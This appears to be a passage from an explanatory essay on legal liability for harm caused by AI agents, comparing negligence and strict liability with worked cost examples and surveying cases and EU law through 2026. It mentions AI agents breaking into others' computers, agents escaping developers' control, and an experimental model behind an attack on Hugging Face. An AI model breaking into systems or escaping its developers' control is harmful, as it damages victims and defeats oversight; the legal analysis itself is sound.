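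Even if the design sometimes fails, giving AI agents legal duties could help victims. An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee did something legally wrong. To apply that rule to an AI agent, courts must first decide what the agent should have done.

### What a developer would pay to prevent and to find out

Negligence and strict liability give developers different reasons to be careful. Courts often explain negligence with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies to AI. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the preventable harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

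Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance each year of breaking into a stranger's computers and causing $10 million of damage. Sealing the agent's network costs $100,000 and lowers the chance to 2%. The remaining 2% comes from a possible hidden flaw. The agent has a 10% chance of having the flaw and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing a break-in that year. A test costing $20,000 would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $50,000. Testing the agent, and repairing it if necessary, therefore costs $25,000 on average.

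The table shows the developer's average yearly cost, including damages, if a court expects a reasonable developer to seal the network but does not know that the test was possible.

| What the developer does | Chance of a break-in | Cost under negligence | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Seals the network | 2% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Seals the network, tests and repairs | 0% | $125,000 | $125,000 |

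Under negligence, a developer that does nothing owes damages only for the break-ins that a sealed network would have prevented (3% × $10 million). Sealing the network is cheaper, and after that the developer owes nothing. Testing would add to its costs and could create a new duty, because a developer that knew of the flaw would have to spend $50,000 to prevent an average of $2 million in damage. The developer therefore has an incentive not to test, as people with undiagnosed HIV may have.

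Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm from the flaw whether or not it knows the flaw exists, so it has a reason to spend $25,000 on testing and repairs to avoid $200,000 in damages. Negligence would give it the same reason if the court knew about the test, because $25,000 is much less than $200,000. Strict liability has an advantage here because the victim does not have to discover what the developer could have found out.

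If no such test existed, the developer would seal the network under either rule. The remaining harm, $200,000 a year on average, would fall on victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. A service that earned the developer $250,000 a year before these costs would be profitable under negligence but not under strict liability. Closing the service would benefit society only if its users gained little more from it than the developer did.

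Neither rule works well against a developer that cannot pay. If the company has only $1 million, doing nothing costs it an average of $30,000 under negligence and $50,000 under strict liability, both less than the price of sealing the network.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability on the ground that advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) raises the difficulty that even strict liability assumes somebody controls the source of danger and can recognise it. This is easier for the owner of a tiger, who knows what tigers do. Weil's supporters can reply that developers now test their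 own models for dangerous abilities, so they recognise the general danger even when they cannot predict a particular accident.

Ordinary damages would still do little to prevent the worst disasters. If a system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the families, and any further liability would cost it nothing. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such disasters in advance. When a system causes a small harm that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

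Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, or $1 million on average. The same release also has a 1% chance of causing a small break-in. If a court would add $100 million in punitive damages after a break-in, the developer faces an average cost of $1 million (1% × $100 million), which gives it as much reason to be careful as a company that could pay for the disaster.

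But the developer might prevent the small harm that would warn of a disaster, and not the disaster itself. If a $50,000 filter cut the chance of a small break-in to 0.1% and did nothing else, it would save the company an average of $900,000 in punitive damages while the disaster remained as likely as before. In comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and replies that the extra damages should be large only for small harms whose prevention also makes the disaster less likely. He also concedes that the scheme will not work well for kinds of disaster that seldom come with a warning.

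The calculation also requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were one in ten million, the damages in the example would be ten times too high. Weil can reply that current law in effect sets the damages for this risk at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one.

Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil in February, says his proposal also includes compulsory liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. This would help with the developer that has only $1 million. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would instead borrow from the rules for nuclear power. Only developers would be liable for catastrophes, and they would be strictly liable up to a limit. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, and the paper argues that liability for very large sums would make companies do less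 without making them more careful. But victims or the public would bear any harm above the limit, which is the harm Weil most wants developers to consider.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly targets the risk developers impose on others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further and argues for strict-liability crimes when agents escape their developers' control and endanger society, similar to those for chemicals that leak into rivers. The case against Acme Markets' president shows that criminal law can work this way. But a conviction also condemns the developer, which is hard to justify if it did everything it reasonably could.

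### The law in October 2026

No court has adopted any of these theories as a whole, but companies have had little success in blaming their software. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

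The most closely watched American case concerned a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued for negligence and defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Gervais and Nay note that the judge could do this without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury could decide.

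The European Union is moving towards strict liability for harm to ordinary consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

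Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding research that others have done. It could still benefit from not doing new research.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by requiring courts, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because the member states and Parliament seemed unlikely to agree on it.

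The withdrawal matters to victims like those of 2026. Only individuals can claim under the Product Liability Directive, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use for work. A company whose systems an agent has broken into cannot claim under it. The directive also does not cover a model that the developer never put on the market or into service, such as the experimental one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. In Europe, a company attacked in this way would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving that the developer was at fault.
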